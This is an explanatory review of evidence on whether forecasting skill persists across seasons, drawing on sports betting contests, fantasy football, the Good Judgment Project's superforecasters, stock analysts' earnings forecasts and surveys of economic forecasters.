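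Levitt (2003), in *How Do Markets Function?*, found little evidence that any bettors could systematically beat the bookmaker. He used data from a 2001–02 online contest in which 285 people made 19,770 picks on 242 games. Their win totals looked like the results of coin tosses, and a bettor's success in one week did not predict success in another. But only 100 of the 285 entered every week, and Levitt filled in the missing picks with simulated coin tosses, which biases the win-total comparison towards finding no skill.

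The spreads were not perfect. From 1980 to 2001, visiting favourites beat the spread only 46.7% of the time, so always betting against them would have won 53.3% of bets, slightly more than the break-even rate. Most contestants backed the favourites. Levitt argues that bookmakers know about this preference and set spreads that profit from it. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a simpler explanation, which is that bookmakers mainly try to be accurate and succeed well enough that beating chance is very hard. Under either explanation, contestants had little room to beat chance, because even the flaw Levitt found was worth only about three extra correct picks per hundred.

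Public computer models also win about half their picks against the spread. Against the Spread's *Past Performance Is No Guarantee Of Future Results*, a post on a personal blog, compared three well-known models with the SuperContest's spreads from 2016 to 2019 and found that they won between 49.8% and 51.5% of the time. Four seasons have about 1,000 games, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and none of the three is clearly different from 50%.

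Reporters choose stories about repeat winners because repeat wins are surprising, so these stories are weak evidence of stronger persistence. *SuperBook VP hits on 70% of picks to win Review-Journal NFL Challenge* reports that Jay Kornegay, a Las Vegas bookmaker, won that contest twice in three years. RotoGrinders' *Friends Tackle In On NFL SuperContest* follows a team that won money in its first SuperContest, tied for 229th the next year and for 1,212th the year after, and then won a smaller version with 94 entrants. The second story covers a complete run of results, good and bad, and someone picking by coin flip might have a similar record.

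### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each contest measured. Only the Fantasy Premier League data yield a year-to-year correlation.

| Contest | Entrants | Games and seasons | Baseline | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy Premier League | 2.6 million in both of the last two seasons | 380 matches a season, 13 seasons | The other managers | Correlation of 0.37–0.47 from year to year |
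| FanDuel | 31,000–312,000 per sport | Varies by player, 2 seasons | 50% wins | Half of variance from skill after 5–40 games, within a season |
| Squiggle | 11 in 2018, 27 in 2024 | 216 games in 2024, 8 seasons | Bookmakers' margins, in the replays | No correlation; one model had seven top tens, then came 22nd |
| Superbru | 150 | 380 matches, 1 season | Always a home win, 45% | Not measurable |
| Predict | 1,260 | At least 15 questions, 1 season | The crowd's average | Not measurable |
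| SuperContest | 515 in the season tested | 85 picks a season | 50% | Leaders won 53.3% of later picks, the bottom group 52.1% |

How skilled a forecaster looks depends a good deal on the baseline. *The comparative accuracy of judgmental and model forecasts of American football games* (Song, Boulier and Stekler, 2007) compared experts with statistical systems over the 2000 and 2001 seasons. According to *Sports Forecasting*, a survey of the field, the 70 experts made nearly 18,000 forecasts. Both the experts and the systems picked the winner about 62% of the time, while the betting market's favourite won 66% of the time. Against the spread, both were right about 50% of the time. The experts did know something about football, since 62% is well above chance, but the spread already reflected what they knew.

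Getty and colleagues make the same point about fantasy sports. If a site priced every athlete at their expected value, all line-ups of the same cost would be equally good, and only luck would decide the contest. Skill helps when prices are wrong. Fantasy Premier League sets prices before the season and then adjusts them according to demand rather than expected points, so an attentive manager can find plenty of bargains.

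More games also make skill easier to detect, but they can't easily make up for a strong baseline. If SuperContest entrants' true success rates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around 50%, about one in nine entrants would be good enough to make money. But luck over a season's 85 picks has a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so a season's reliability would be only 0.12, and even a leader's record would mostly reflect luck. Matching Fantasy Premier League's reliability of 0.43 would take about 470 picks, or more than five seasons. The coin-flip results are therefore compatible with a minority of skilled bettors whom a single season cannot identify.

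Rankings persist more from season to season when entrants vary widely in skill, because beginners and people who have lost interest reliably do badly. Millions of casual players can enter Fantasy Premier League for free, whereas Squiggle screens out poor models before the season starts. Squiggle's forecasters may therefore all be skilled and still change rank every year.

The strongest evidence of persistence in sports also comes from games that test something other than probability forecasting. Fantasy managers never state the chance that a striker will score. Their success depends on research, budgeting, knowing the rules and some simple planning. For example, each manager has a bonus that counts the substitutes' points for one round. In 2018–19, 79% of the top 10,000 managers saved it for round 35, when many teams played twice, compared with 29% of the rest. The top group earned an average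 of 23 points from it, compared with 14 for the others. Managers who plan like this will probably do so again next year, but that is little reason to expect them to be able to tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance.

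## Tournaments on world events

Unlike fantasy football managers, entrants in tournaments on world events have to state probabilities for elections, wars, treaties and prices. Much of the evidence that forecasting skill persists comes from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Writers on forecasting usually cite the year-to-year correlation of 0.65 in forecasters' performance and the roughly 70% of superforecasters who kept their status. Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

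### How the project picked its superforecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015, in four seasons of about nine months. AI Impacts notes that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose or leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. The seasons had 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions. Questions in the first two seasons stayed open for 102 days on average.

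Five university research groups competed, each with its own volunteers and methods. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes what the winning group did. The group's volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They earned $150 for taking part in the first season and $250 in the second, however accurate they were. The rewards for accuracy were places on a leaderboard and, later, promotion.

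After the first season the project took the five best performers from each of its 12 experimental groups and put these 60 people, the first superforecasters, into five elite teams. The project calls them the top 2%, although 60 is nearer 3% of the 2,246 people who started. Volunteers who had worked alone competed only against each other for places. Three of the 12 groups traded on prediction markets instead of stating probabilities, so 15 of the 60 qualified through play-money profits. In later seasons the project invited anyone in the top 2% of their group's leaderboard, and the number of superforecasters grew to 126 in the third season and 261 in the fourth.

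The elite teams then forecast a new set of questions. The table gives average second-season Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, for questions that were open for at least a month.

| Group, second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
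| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last.

The elite teams kept their advantage two seasons later. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues combined each group's forecasts on the 136 questions of the fourth season. The elite teams' combined forecast scored 0.156, against 0.203 for ordinary teams with three times as many people. Even two elite teams, with 24 to 28 members in total, beat a simple average of forecasts from more than 300 ordinary forecasters. Both groups were well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The whole difference was in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

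The project also claimed to have beaten professionals, but the baseline is less clear. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on the project's book *Superforecasting*, reports that the volunteers did 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. AI Impacts describes the losing side more exactly, as a prediction market inside the intelligence community, and gives the margin as 25 or 30%. Part of such a margin can come from how a group combines its forecasts. In its third season, the project randomly assigned volunteers to two kinds of play-money market and gave both the same 147 questions. Prices scored 0.245 in the kind where people traded with each other and 0.211, or 14% better, in the kind where they traded with an automated market maker.

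### The 0.65 and the 70%

AI Impacts traces both figures, the 0.65 correlation and the 70% return rate, to one page of *Superforecasting*, which Philip Tetlock, one of the project's two leaders, wrote with Dan Gardner. Slate Star Codex uses them to argue that superforecasters were not just lucky. But with a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of superforecasters would return to the top 2%. A 70% return rate would require a correlation of about 0.95.

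AI Impacts takes "kept their status" to mean finishing in the top 2% again. The project's rule was looser. Atanasov and colleagues explain that people who had once qualified stayed superforecasters unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary crowd. But counting the people who stayed doesn't give 70% either. Of the 60 superforecasters in the second season, 49 (82%) were still in the elite teams in the third, and 107 of the third season's 126 (85%) were active in the fourth.

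The figures fit together if promotion improved people's scores. Regression to the mean should have lowered the top 2%'s scores by about 0.85 standard deviations in the second season, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of such a fall in their 2014 paper. If being in an elite team raised every superforecaster's score by that amount, about 68% of them would finish above the cutoff for the top 2% of ordinary forecasters, which is very close to 70%.

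A gain of 0.85 standard deviations is large but believable. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 a correlation of 0.30 between accuracy and belonging to an ordinary team, which amounts to a gain of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Only 15 of the first 60 superforecasters came from teams, so most of the others were benefiting from a team for the first time, and with better teammates than on an ordinary team. This doesn't prove that the book's 70% was calculated this way, but if it was, the figure combines the effect of selecting people with the effect of promoting them.

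The 0.65 also looks high beside the correlations between leaderboard ranks that Atanasov and colleagues calculated, which were 0.37 for 412 forecasters and 0.44 for 244. Allowing only for sampling error, the 0.44 could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.54, still well below 0.65.

Some of the gap comes from who is in the sample. Atanasov and colleagues left out everyone who became a superforecaster, but removing the top 2% would lower a correlation of 0.65 only to about 0.63. They also ranked people within their experimental groups, which removes the lasting advantage of having a team or some training. Going by the 2015 correlations, those advantages account for about 12% of the variation in scores, and removing them as well lowers the correlation to about 0.58. The leaderboard also filled in scores for skipped questions, which may explain much of the rest. Someone who answered 30 of the second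 season's 114 questions was given an average score on the other 84.

So the correlation for one of these seasons could be between about 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the scoring and on who is in the sample. Where it falls in that range makes a big difference to how many top forecasters would repeat their result. At 0.4, only about 12% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again.

### Traders' profits

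The project's prediction markets provide a different kind of record, because their leaderboard ranked volunteers by how much play money they had at the end of the season. Everyone began with $10,000 and traded contracts that paid $100 if an event happened and nothing if it didn't.

Profits persisted much less than Brier scores did. Atanasov and colleagues found that traders' profits had a correlation of 0.25 between the second and third seasons (237 traders) and 0.18 between the third and fourth (508 traders). The correlation for forecasters between the third and fourth seasons was 0.44, and the gap between the two groups is far too wide to be chance. The gap between the second and third seasons could be chance. A trader who finished 2 standard deviations above average could expect to finish only about 0.4 standard deviations above average the next season, half of what a forecaster with the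 same finish could expect.

The researchers had predicted this, because a single bet can decide a trader's season. Someone who spent $5,000 on contracts at $50 each would have either $15,000 or $5,000 after that one question. A single question affects a Brier score much less, since the worst possible forecast scores 2 and so adds at most 0.018 to the average over a season of 114 questions. The leaderboard probably made things worse, since ranking people by final balance rewards large bets, just as a prize for first place rewards exaggerated forecasts.

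These correlations leave out the top 2% of traders, who had moved to the elite groups, so a small set of consistently profitable traders could exist without showing up in them. The correlations also don't carry over easily to commercial markets. When real money is at stake, losers tend to quit and winners can afford bigger bets, and either effect could make profits look more or less persistent.

### Discovered or created

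Mellers gives four reasons for the superforecasters' success: mental abilities and thinking styles, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a better working environment. She sums up superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". The size of each part is unclear because promotion changed several things at once. New superforecasters got a title, talented teammates and, after the second season, workshops with paid travel. Everyone who qualified got the same offer, so the project had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who were not promoted.

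The project's leaders have stressed how much the elite teams improved their members. Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the 2% of forecasters chosen for these teams became more accurate once they were together "in more ways than we could possibly have imagined". In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, she says that picking these forecasters and putting them in elite teams was the project's strongest intervention, and recalls that they worked harder together.

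The third season gives some support for this view. All 126 superforecasters worked in elite teams that season, but they had qualified by different routes. Newcomers who had worked alone scored 0.196, those from ordinary teams 0.193, and those from the prediction markets 0.191. The traders should have been the weakest group, because little of a trader's rank carries over to the next season. If they did as well as the others, much of the superforecasters' accuracy may have come from working in elite teams. But the sample had only 21 traders, so the comparison could have missed a real gap of 0.01 or more.

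Superforecasters in their second year did better than all of these newcomers, at 0.171. Practice is the obvious explanation, but there are two others. Eleven of the original 60 had left, though even if they were the worst 11, their leaving would account for only about 0.01 of the 0.025 gap. The first selection may also have taken the best people, so the next year's top 2% came from a field without them and may have been less talented.

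The best evidence for discovery comes from the fourth season, when the project put 122 superforecasters into a market of their own. They traded individually, and 100 of them had never been in an elite team. Their market scored 0.173, compared with 0.215 for a market of 404 ordinary traders. This improvement of 0.042 was almost as large as the 0.047 gap between elite and ordinary teams. So selecting people by their record improved the forecasts even when they didn't work in teams.

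This comparison has weaknesses too. Two-thirds of the ordinary traders had joined that season, whereas nearly all the superforecasters had at least a year's practice, and their title still gave them a reason to try harder. The scores also measure the market as a whole, so they show that a group chosen on last season's results did better this season, but not which of its members did.

Randomising promotion would better separate forecasters' existing skill from the effect of being promoted. The organisers could take, say, the top 4% of a season, promote a random half, and leave the rest in their old groups without telling them how close they had come. The next season, the unpromoted half's lead over the ordinary field would measure the skill the ranking had identified, and the promoted half's lead over the unpromoted half would measure the effect of promotion. Putting some average forecasters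 into equally well-supported teams would also show whether the environment helps average forecasters too or only those who were already good.

Even without a lottery, comparing people who just made the top 2% with people who just missed it can show the effect of promotion. The two groups are almost equally good, so any gap between them the next season must come mostly from promotion. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) used it on data from the tournament, together with the random assignment of 982 people to work alone or in teams, and concluded that teamwork itself makes people more accurate. The more cooperative teams did better, as did those whose discussions used more explicit reasoning about probability. Mellers and colleagues had found a modest correlation of about 0.2 between how much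 people commented in their teams and how accurate they were. These findings show that some of the skill was created, but they don't measure how much was discovered, which is the part that matters to somebody choosing among forecasters on past results alone.

Part of the skill that persists is probably diligence. In the split-half comparison by Atanasov and Himmelstein, scores for people's last forecasts on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between the halves, compared with 0.68 for their first forecasts. A good last forecast depends on following the news for months, and people who do that on one question tend to do it on the next.

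### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, asked three research groups to combine human judgment with machine models. The organisers assigned forecasters to the groups at random, so no group could win by recruiting better people. Because each season lasted only six to eight months, the groups had to identify good forecasters while it was under way.

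Himmelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied one group's forecasters in the 2018 and 2019 seasons. The first season had 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts. They could answer as few of the 188 questions as they liked, and answered 14 on average. The second had 547 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had to make at least five forecasts a week to get paid, and answered 55 of the 398 questions on average.

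Atanasov and Himmelstein report that people's scores on the earlier and later halves of the questions correlated at 0.36 for the volunteers and 0.54 for the paid workers. These are reliabilities for half a season, and the formula 2r/(1 + r), which Getty and colleagues' fantasy sports measure also reduces to, gives about 0.53 and 0.70 for a full one. One would expect a higher figure for the workers, who answered four times as many questions. These forecasters couldn't be promoted to elite teams midway, so promotion can't have produced the persistence.

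Everyone had also taken psychological tests before the season began. The volunteers' version had 106 items and took 51 minutes. It covered number puzzles, reasoning and open-mindedness, and included a true-or-false quiz on politics. The paid workers took a 36-item version. Together with age, gender and education, the tests explained 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between volunteers and 11% between workers.

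Tests of numerical reasoning predicted accuracy best. Among the workers, a number-series test and a short test of statistical reasoning each correlated with accuracy at about 0.3. Open-mindedness correlated with accuracy at 0.15 among the volunteers and not at all among the workers, but the workers' answers to that questionnaire were so inconsistent that it may have measured nothing. Education predicted accuracy among the volunteers but hardly at all among the workers, only 11% of whom had a degree.

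Track records soon predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. To find out when, Himmelstein and colleagues estimated each person's ability after the first 10 questions had resolved, then after 20, and so on up to 80 (in the second season, every 20 questions up to 200). Each time, they used the estimate, the tests and the number of forecasts the person had made to predict accuracy on questions that resolved later.

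In both seasons, once 20 questions had resolved, a person's record predicted their later accuracy better than the tests did. For the volunteers, the best predictor was the number of forecasts they had made, including revisions, until about 40 questions had resolved, when past accuracy became the better one. For the paid workers, past accuracy was the best predictor from the first 20 questions, probably because the weekly quota meant that everyone did a similar amount of work.

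Estimates of ability kept improving as more questions resolved. After 80 resolved questions, the best model, which used item response theory, explained 57% of the lasting differences between volunteers. For the workers, it explained 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200. A plain average of standardized scores explained 34% for the volunteers after 80 questions.

The thresholds of 20 and 40 count the questions that the tournament had resolved, not the ones that each person had answered. An average volunteer answered 14 of 188 questions, which implies about three of the first 40, though the true number is somewhat higher because the analysis included only people who had forecast early on. A record that short can still predict accuracy better than a test that explains only 14% of the differences. For the volunteers, adding the record improved the model only after about 60 questions, according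 to a standard statistical check that penalises complicated models. Showing that one particular member of a group is skilled takes far more evidence than predicting accuracy across the whole group.

The organisers wanted to combine forecasts, and a rough idea of who was good was enough for that. When Himmelstein and colleagues gave more weight to people with higher estimated skill, the group's forecasts improved in both seasons. The method of estimating skill made little difference.

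### Spotting skill before the questions resolve

Some questions take years to resolve, so researchers have looked for signs of skill that don't depend on outcomes. One of the most successful is how close a forecaster's predictions are to the crowd's. A proxy score measures this with the Brier formula, using the crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome. If the crowd says 70% and a forecaster says 60%, the proxy score on the doubled scale is 2 × (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.02, and the organisers can calculate it the same day.

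Proxy scoring, which scores people against the crowd's combined forecast, works because that forecast is more accurate than most of the crowd's members. In an early test with Good Judgment Project data, researchers gave people proxy scores on 30 questions and then compared pairs of them on other questions. The person with the better proxy score was also more accurate about 65% of the time, which is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.45. In a later study, 175 people answered only 11 questions, five times each over several weeks. The correlation between proxy scores on some of the questions and actual accuracy on the others was 0.44.

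Atanasov and Himmelstein compared several measures in their sample of 515 volunteers. They calculated each measure on half of a person's questions and correlated it with accuracy on the other half, except for the tests, which people took separately. The table omits the signs of the correlations, so a higher number means a more useful measure.

| Measure | Needs outcomes? | Correlation with accuracy |
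|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Yes | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd, all forecasts | No | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | No | 0.52 |
| Making small revisions, not large ones | No | 0.45 |
| Revising often | No | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | No | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | No | 0.10 |

Forecasters' first forecasts alone indicate their skill nearly as well as all their forecasts do, so an organiser could learn a good deal within days of opening a set of questions. Volunteers who attempted more questions were less accurate (the number attempted had a correlation of 0.25 with error), but those who revised their forecasts more were more accurate. Careful attention to a few questions seems to be a better sign of skill than a forecast on every question.

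Proxy scores based on closeness to the crowd penalize a forecaster who is right when the crowd is wrong, so they are better at finding poor forecasters than outstanding ones, as the 11-question study confirmed. These 515 volunteers worked alone, so those whose forecasts were close to the crowd's mostly got there by their own judgment. But on a platform that displays the crowd's forecast, anyone can get an excellent proxy score by copying it.

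Short proficiency tests are another option, and some newer ones have predicted accuracy better than general intelligence tests. The Coherence Forecasting Scale checks whether a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance of happening by June and a 50% chance of happening by December has broken those rules, since anything that happens by June has also happened by December. Scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.50 on the 18-item version and 0.39 on a 9-item version. Another recent test includes questions with no correct answer and records who skips them. Its scores had a correlation of 0.46 with accuracy.

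Those correlations are higher than the 0.15 to 0.30 that tests of reasoning and numeracy usually reach, but the comparison is not fair because each correlation came from a different set of people and questions. The coherence study measured accuracy on only 11 events, while the rankings in the project's own tournament used forecasts on more than a hundred questions a season. A test like this is most useful before forecasters have a record, for deciding whose forecasts to collect or weight more heavily.

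## Stock analysts and economic forecasters

Stock analysts and economists forecast for a living, and some of their records go back decades, whereas the volunteers in the world-events tournaments forecast in their spare time for a few seasons at most. Researchers have looked for persistent skill in professional forecasts of company profits, the direction of share prices, and economic growth and inflation. The evidence is clearest for profits. For share prices and the economy, researchers have reached opposite conclusions from similar data, mostly because they separated skill from luck in different ways.

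### Forecasts of company earnings

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage firm and publishes earnings-per-share forecasts for a set of companies. The forecasts are easy to score because companies announce their actual earnings, but they are hard to compare fairly. Suppose one analyst forecasts in January that a company will earn $2.10 a share, another forecasts $2.04 in November, and the company earns $2.00. The second forecast is closer, but the second analyst had ten more months of news. Some companies are also harder to forecast than others, and some years are harder for everyone. A fair test compares analysts who forecast the same company's earnings for the same year at about the same time.

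Six studies from 1976 to 1991, listed in Sinha, Brown and Das (1997), *A Re-Examination of Financial Analysts' Differential Earnings Forecast Accuracy*, suggested that no analysts were more accurate than the rest. Stickel (1992), in *Reputation and Performance among Security Analysts*, found that members of the All-America Research Team were more accurate than other analysts who had forecast the same company on the same date. The magazine *Institutional Investor* compiles this list of star analysts from investors' votes. The stars also issued forecasts more often. Share prices rose more after the stars' large upward revisions than after other analysts', but there was almost no difference after large downward ones.

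Stickel's result shows that a group of well-regarded analysts was better on average, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found the better analysts from their past errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this by measuring analysts' accuracy in one period and checking whether it held in later forecasts. They concluded that some superior analysts can be identified in advance, and that an average of analysts' forecasts should give them more weight.

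Their persistence results were strongest when they judged analysts on a single year's record. In the skill-plus-luck model, where skill is constant, a longer record should predict better. For example, if scores in successive years had a correlation of 0.3, a three-year average would have a correlation of 0.41 with the next year's score. One year can predict better than three only if analysts' relative accuracy changes, perhaps because they take on new companies or move to a new employer. Fantasy football managers' scores drifted in the same way.

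Practice seems to explain little of the difference in accuracy between analysts. *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts* (Jacob, Lys and Neale, 1999) found that more experienced analysts were more accurate, but that the link disappeared after controlling for each analyst's aptitude for forecasting the particular company. The most likely explanation is that analysts who forecast a company badly stop covering it, which leaves the good forecasters with the long records. The analyst's brokerage firm did make a difference to accuracy.

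*Are Analysts All Alike?* (Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues, 2008) also found some persistence in accuracy, and linked it to experience, timely forecasts, breadth of coverage and the size of the brokerage. An analyst at a large firm may have better data and more assistants, so some of the persistence in an analyst's record may come from the employer, just as some of the persistence among tournament volunteers came from their teams. A star analyst who changes firms may therefore become less accurate.

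### What herding does to a ranking

Analysts can see each other's forecasts before they publish their own, and many stay close to the consensus, the average of the published forecasts. This is often safer for their careers, because an analyst who is wrong along with everyone else attracts little blame. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified earnings forecasts as bold or herding and found that the bold ones were more accurate. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a large brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries.

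Herding makes a ranking of analysts less informative. Suppose every analyst moves halfway from their own estimate to the consensus, which then turns out to be much too high. Analysts below the consensus score better and those above it score worse, mostly by luck. As with the Brier score, halving the distance from the consensus halves the effect of luck but cuts the lasting penalty for poor estimates to a quarter. Differences in skill are then half as large relative to luck, so it takes about four times as many forecasts to tell the good analysts from the poor ones.

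The few analysts who strayed furthest from the consensus take the top and bottom places in such a ranking, and which of them comes top depends a good deal on whether the actual result was above or below the consensus. Analysts who stay close to the consensus fill the middle. Many of them will be there again the following year, but that is no evidence of how good their own judgment is.

### Stock recommendations

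To make money for clients, an analyst has to know something that the share price doesn't already reflect. Researchers look for evidence of this in excess return, roughly what a share earned beyond what investors would have expected given how the market moved. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2004), in *Do Security Analysts Exhibit Persistent Differences in Stock Picking Ability?*, ranked analysts by the excess returns that followed their past recommendation changes. The analysts with the best records continued to outperform the others, and those with the worst continued to underperform.

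Investors seem to know who the better analysts are, because share prices responded to the differences between them within the five trading days around a change of recommendation. The response was incomplete, since the shares still earned excess returns over the next one to three months, and these were higher when the analyst had a better record. In Kellogg Insight's *Bucks not a matter of luck*, Walther asks, "Can you earn greater returns following their advice?" When the researchers tested a trading strategy that followed the previously successful analysts, it was unprofitable. Trading costs are a likely reason, since the strategy requires a trade every time one of these analysts changes a recommendation.

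*Do Accurate Earnings Forecasts Facilitate Superior Investment Recommendations?* (2003) found that analysts who forecast earnings more accurately also make significantly more profitable recommendations. But accuracy can persist for years while the profits from it disappear, because prices react to analysts and earnings mostly don't. An analyst's skill at forecasting a retailer's earnings doesn't make them harder to forecast the next year. If the same analyst is known to be good at picking stocks, investors buy as soon as a recommendation comes out, and the price rises before most clients can act. Bookmakers' point spreads had a similar effect on American football contests.

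### Do star rankings predict anything?

For Institutional Investor's All-America team, about 4,000 investment professionals name their favourite analysts. In *The Disturbing Bias Behind the All-America Research Team Vote*, the magazine acknowledges that critics fault the survey for not measuring stock picking or accuracy, and that some call it a beauty pageant. Voters rank stock picking and accurate earnings forecasts near the bottom of their criteria, below industry knowledge and integrity. *The Wall Street Journal*, by contrast, said that it ranked analysts on performance alone.

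*Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?* (Emery and Li, 2009) examined both rankings from 1993 to 2005, using a sample of 5,941 analysts (HKUST, 2013). How widely investors recognised an analyst mattered most for getting onto either list, and performance mattered less. But for analysts who were already *Wall Street Journal* stars, the only significant factor in making the list again was how well their recommendations had done compared with others in their industry.

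Emery and Li then followed the stars for a year after their selection. The *Institutional Investor* stars did no better than other analysts in their recommendations or earnings forecasts. The *Wall Street Journal* stars' earnings forecasts were no better than average, and their recommendations were significantly worse than other analysts'. If the newspaper had picked lucky analysts, regression to the mean should have made their recommendations about average the next year, so the below-average result needs another explanation, such as stars sticking with a kind of stock that had done well and then fell out of favour.

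These findings depend somewhat on the years in the sample. *Anatomy of the Financial Analyst Rankings*, an earlier version of the research covering 1994 to 2001, found that the *Institutional Investor* stars' earnings forecasts were modestly but significantly more accurate than other analysts' in the year after selection. An advantage that small can easily be significant in one sample and not in another.

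Fang and Yasuda (2014), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, did find an advantage for All-America analysts, or stars. They measured the risk-adjusted returns from following analysts' buy and sell recommendations from 1994 to 2009. For investors who got the recommendations early, the stars' advice earned up to 0.6% a month more than other analysts', or about 7% a year. For everyone else, the advantage was 0.3% a month, or nearly 4% a year, and it came only from the buy recommendations of the top-ranked stars.

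The stars had this advantage both before and after their election, so it was not just a result of their fame. It also persisted after Regulation FD, a US rule that stopped companies from giving important news to selected analysts before the public, so private tips are an unlikely explanation. Fang and Yasuda conclude that the voters can recognise skill and profit from it, and that other investors gain less because they hear the advice later.

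Kucheev, Ruiz and Sorensson (2015), in *Star sell-side analysts listed by Institutional Investor, The Wall Street Journal*, compared four lists of star analysts over the years 2003 to 2013 and found that the *Wall Street Journal* list was the most profitable to follow. Buying the shares its stars recommended and betting against those they disliked earned an abnormal return of 1.58% a month, or about 21% a year. This is hard to reconcile with Emery and Li's result for the same newspaper, although the two periods share only three years, and Emery and Li compared stars with other analysts, while Kucheev and colleagues compared one list of stars with another.

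Real differences in stock-picking skill would be hard to see in one analyst's record. Suppose an analyst's recommendations beat those of an average colleague by 0.3% a month, and that luck gives the monthly gap between them a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. After a year the better analyst's expected lead is 3.6 points, but the standard deviation is 10.4 points, so the better analyst is ahead only 64% of the time. The expected lead would take 400 months, or 33 years, to reach two standard deviations. Researchers can detect a gap of this size by averaging over hundreds of analysts, but not by ranking individuals. *How Skilled Are Security Analysts?* uses the averaging approach and models the whole population as a mixture of skill groups. Two groups fitted the analysts' results better than a larger number did.

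The rankings can persist without any lasting difference in skill, because voters remember names. *A stochastic model of superstardom* tests whether luck could explain who gets onto the All-America team. In its model of luck, one selection makes another more likely even among equally talented analysts. The actual pattern of selections did not fit the model, and the paper attributes selection to skill. But the result doesn't rule out other causes of repeated selection, such as a large employer or good contacts with voters.

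### Shuffling economists' errors

In 1990 the economist Roy Batchelor published "All Forecasters Are Equal". *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?* (D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, 2010) traces his conclusion to a study by another economist, Herman Stekler, of the Blue Chip survey of US economic forecasts from 1977 to 1982. Stekler took the 24 organisations, out of 31, that had answered every time, ranked them in each period and added up each one's ranks, so that a consistently good forecaster would have a low total.

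If K forecasters are equally good, each one's total after N periods should be close to N(K + 1)/2. The test statistic adds up the squared distances from that figure:

g = 12 × Σ(total − N(K + 1)/2)² / (N × K × (K + 1)).

If the forecasters had equal ability, g would average K − 1, which is 23 for this survey. A much larger value would mean that the totals differed by more than luck could explain. Stekler had used the wrong formula for the variance. After Batchelor corrected it, the results for growth and inflation were not significant even at the 10% level.

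A test on 24 forecasters over six years could easily miss real differences, so Batchelor's title went further than his evidence. The method also discards everyone who ever missed a survey, and because it uses only ranks, a forecaster who is usually close but occasionally makes a very large error can still score well.

D'Agostino and colleagues designed a test without these flaws and applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968. They used 309 people's forecasts of output growth and inflation, for the current quarter and for a year ahead. The average person stayed for 20 forecasts. The test has six steps.

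1. Divide each person's squared error by the average squared error of everyone who forecast that quarter. A result of 2 means a squared error twice the average. This way, nobody suffers for having taken part in a hard quarter.
2. Average these results over all the quarters in which the person took part. A score of 1 is typical, and lower is better.
3. Take the actual errors from each quarter and hand them out at random to the people who took part that quarter. Someone who was in the survey from 1968 to 1979 has a simulated counterpart with the same dates, but with errors drawn from the whole field.
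4. Calculate every simulated person's score and sort the scores from best to worst.
5. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times. This gives the range of scores that luck alone produces at each position: the best, the top 5%, the median and so on.
6. Compare the real score at each position with the range for the same position.

The last step allows for the size of the field, since the real best forecaster has to beat the best of 309 equally good ones. The table gives the results for current-quarter growth, with the range that covers 90% of the shuffles in brackets.

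| Forecasters included | Top 5% | Top 25% | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 309 | 0.25 (0.16–0.33) | 0.58 (0.63–0.71) | 0.79 (0.87–0.93) | 21.5 (3.7–15.8) |
| At least 10 forecasts | 0.50 (0.53–0.63) | 0.66 (0.76–0.82) | 0.83 (0.92–0.98) | 6.7 (2.0–3.4) |
| At least 10 forecasts, without the worst fifth | 0.59 (0.59–0.69) | 0.73 (0.81–0.86) | 0.94 (0.95–1.00) | 2.2 (1.6–2.5) |

Among all participants, the forecaster at the top 5% mark scored well within the range of luck, partly because people who answered only two or three surveys can reach the top by chance. Among people with at least 10 forecasts, the best forecasters of current inflation and of growth a year ahead were better than luck would explain, but the best forecasters of current growth and of inflation a year ahead were not. The worst scores were far too bad to be luck, and D'Agostino and colleagues suggest that the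 people with those scores may not have taken the survey seriously. After removing the worst fifth, they found very limited evidence of differences among the rest and concluded that most participants have roughly equal ability.

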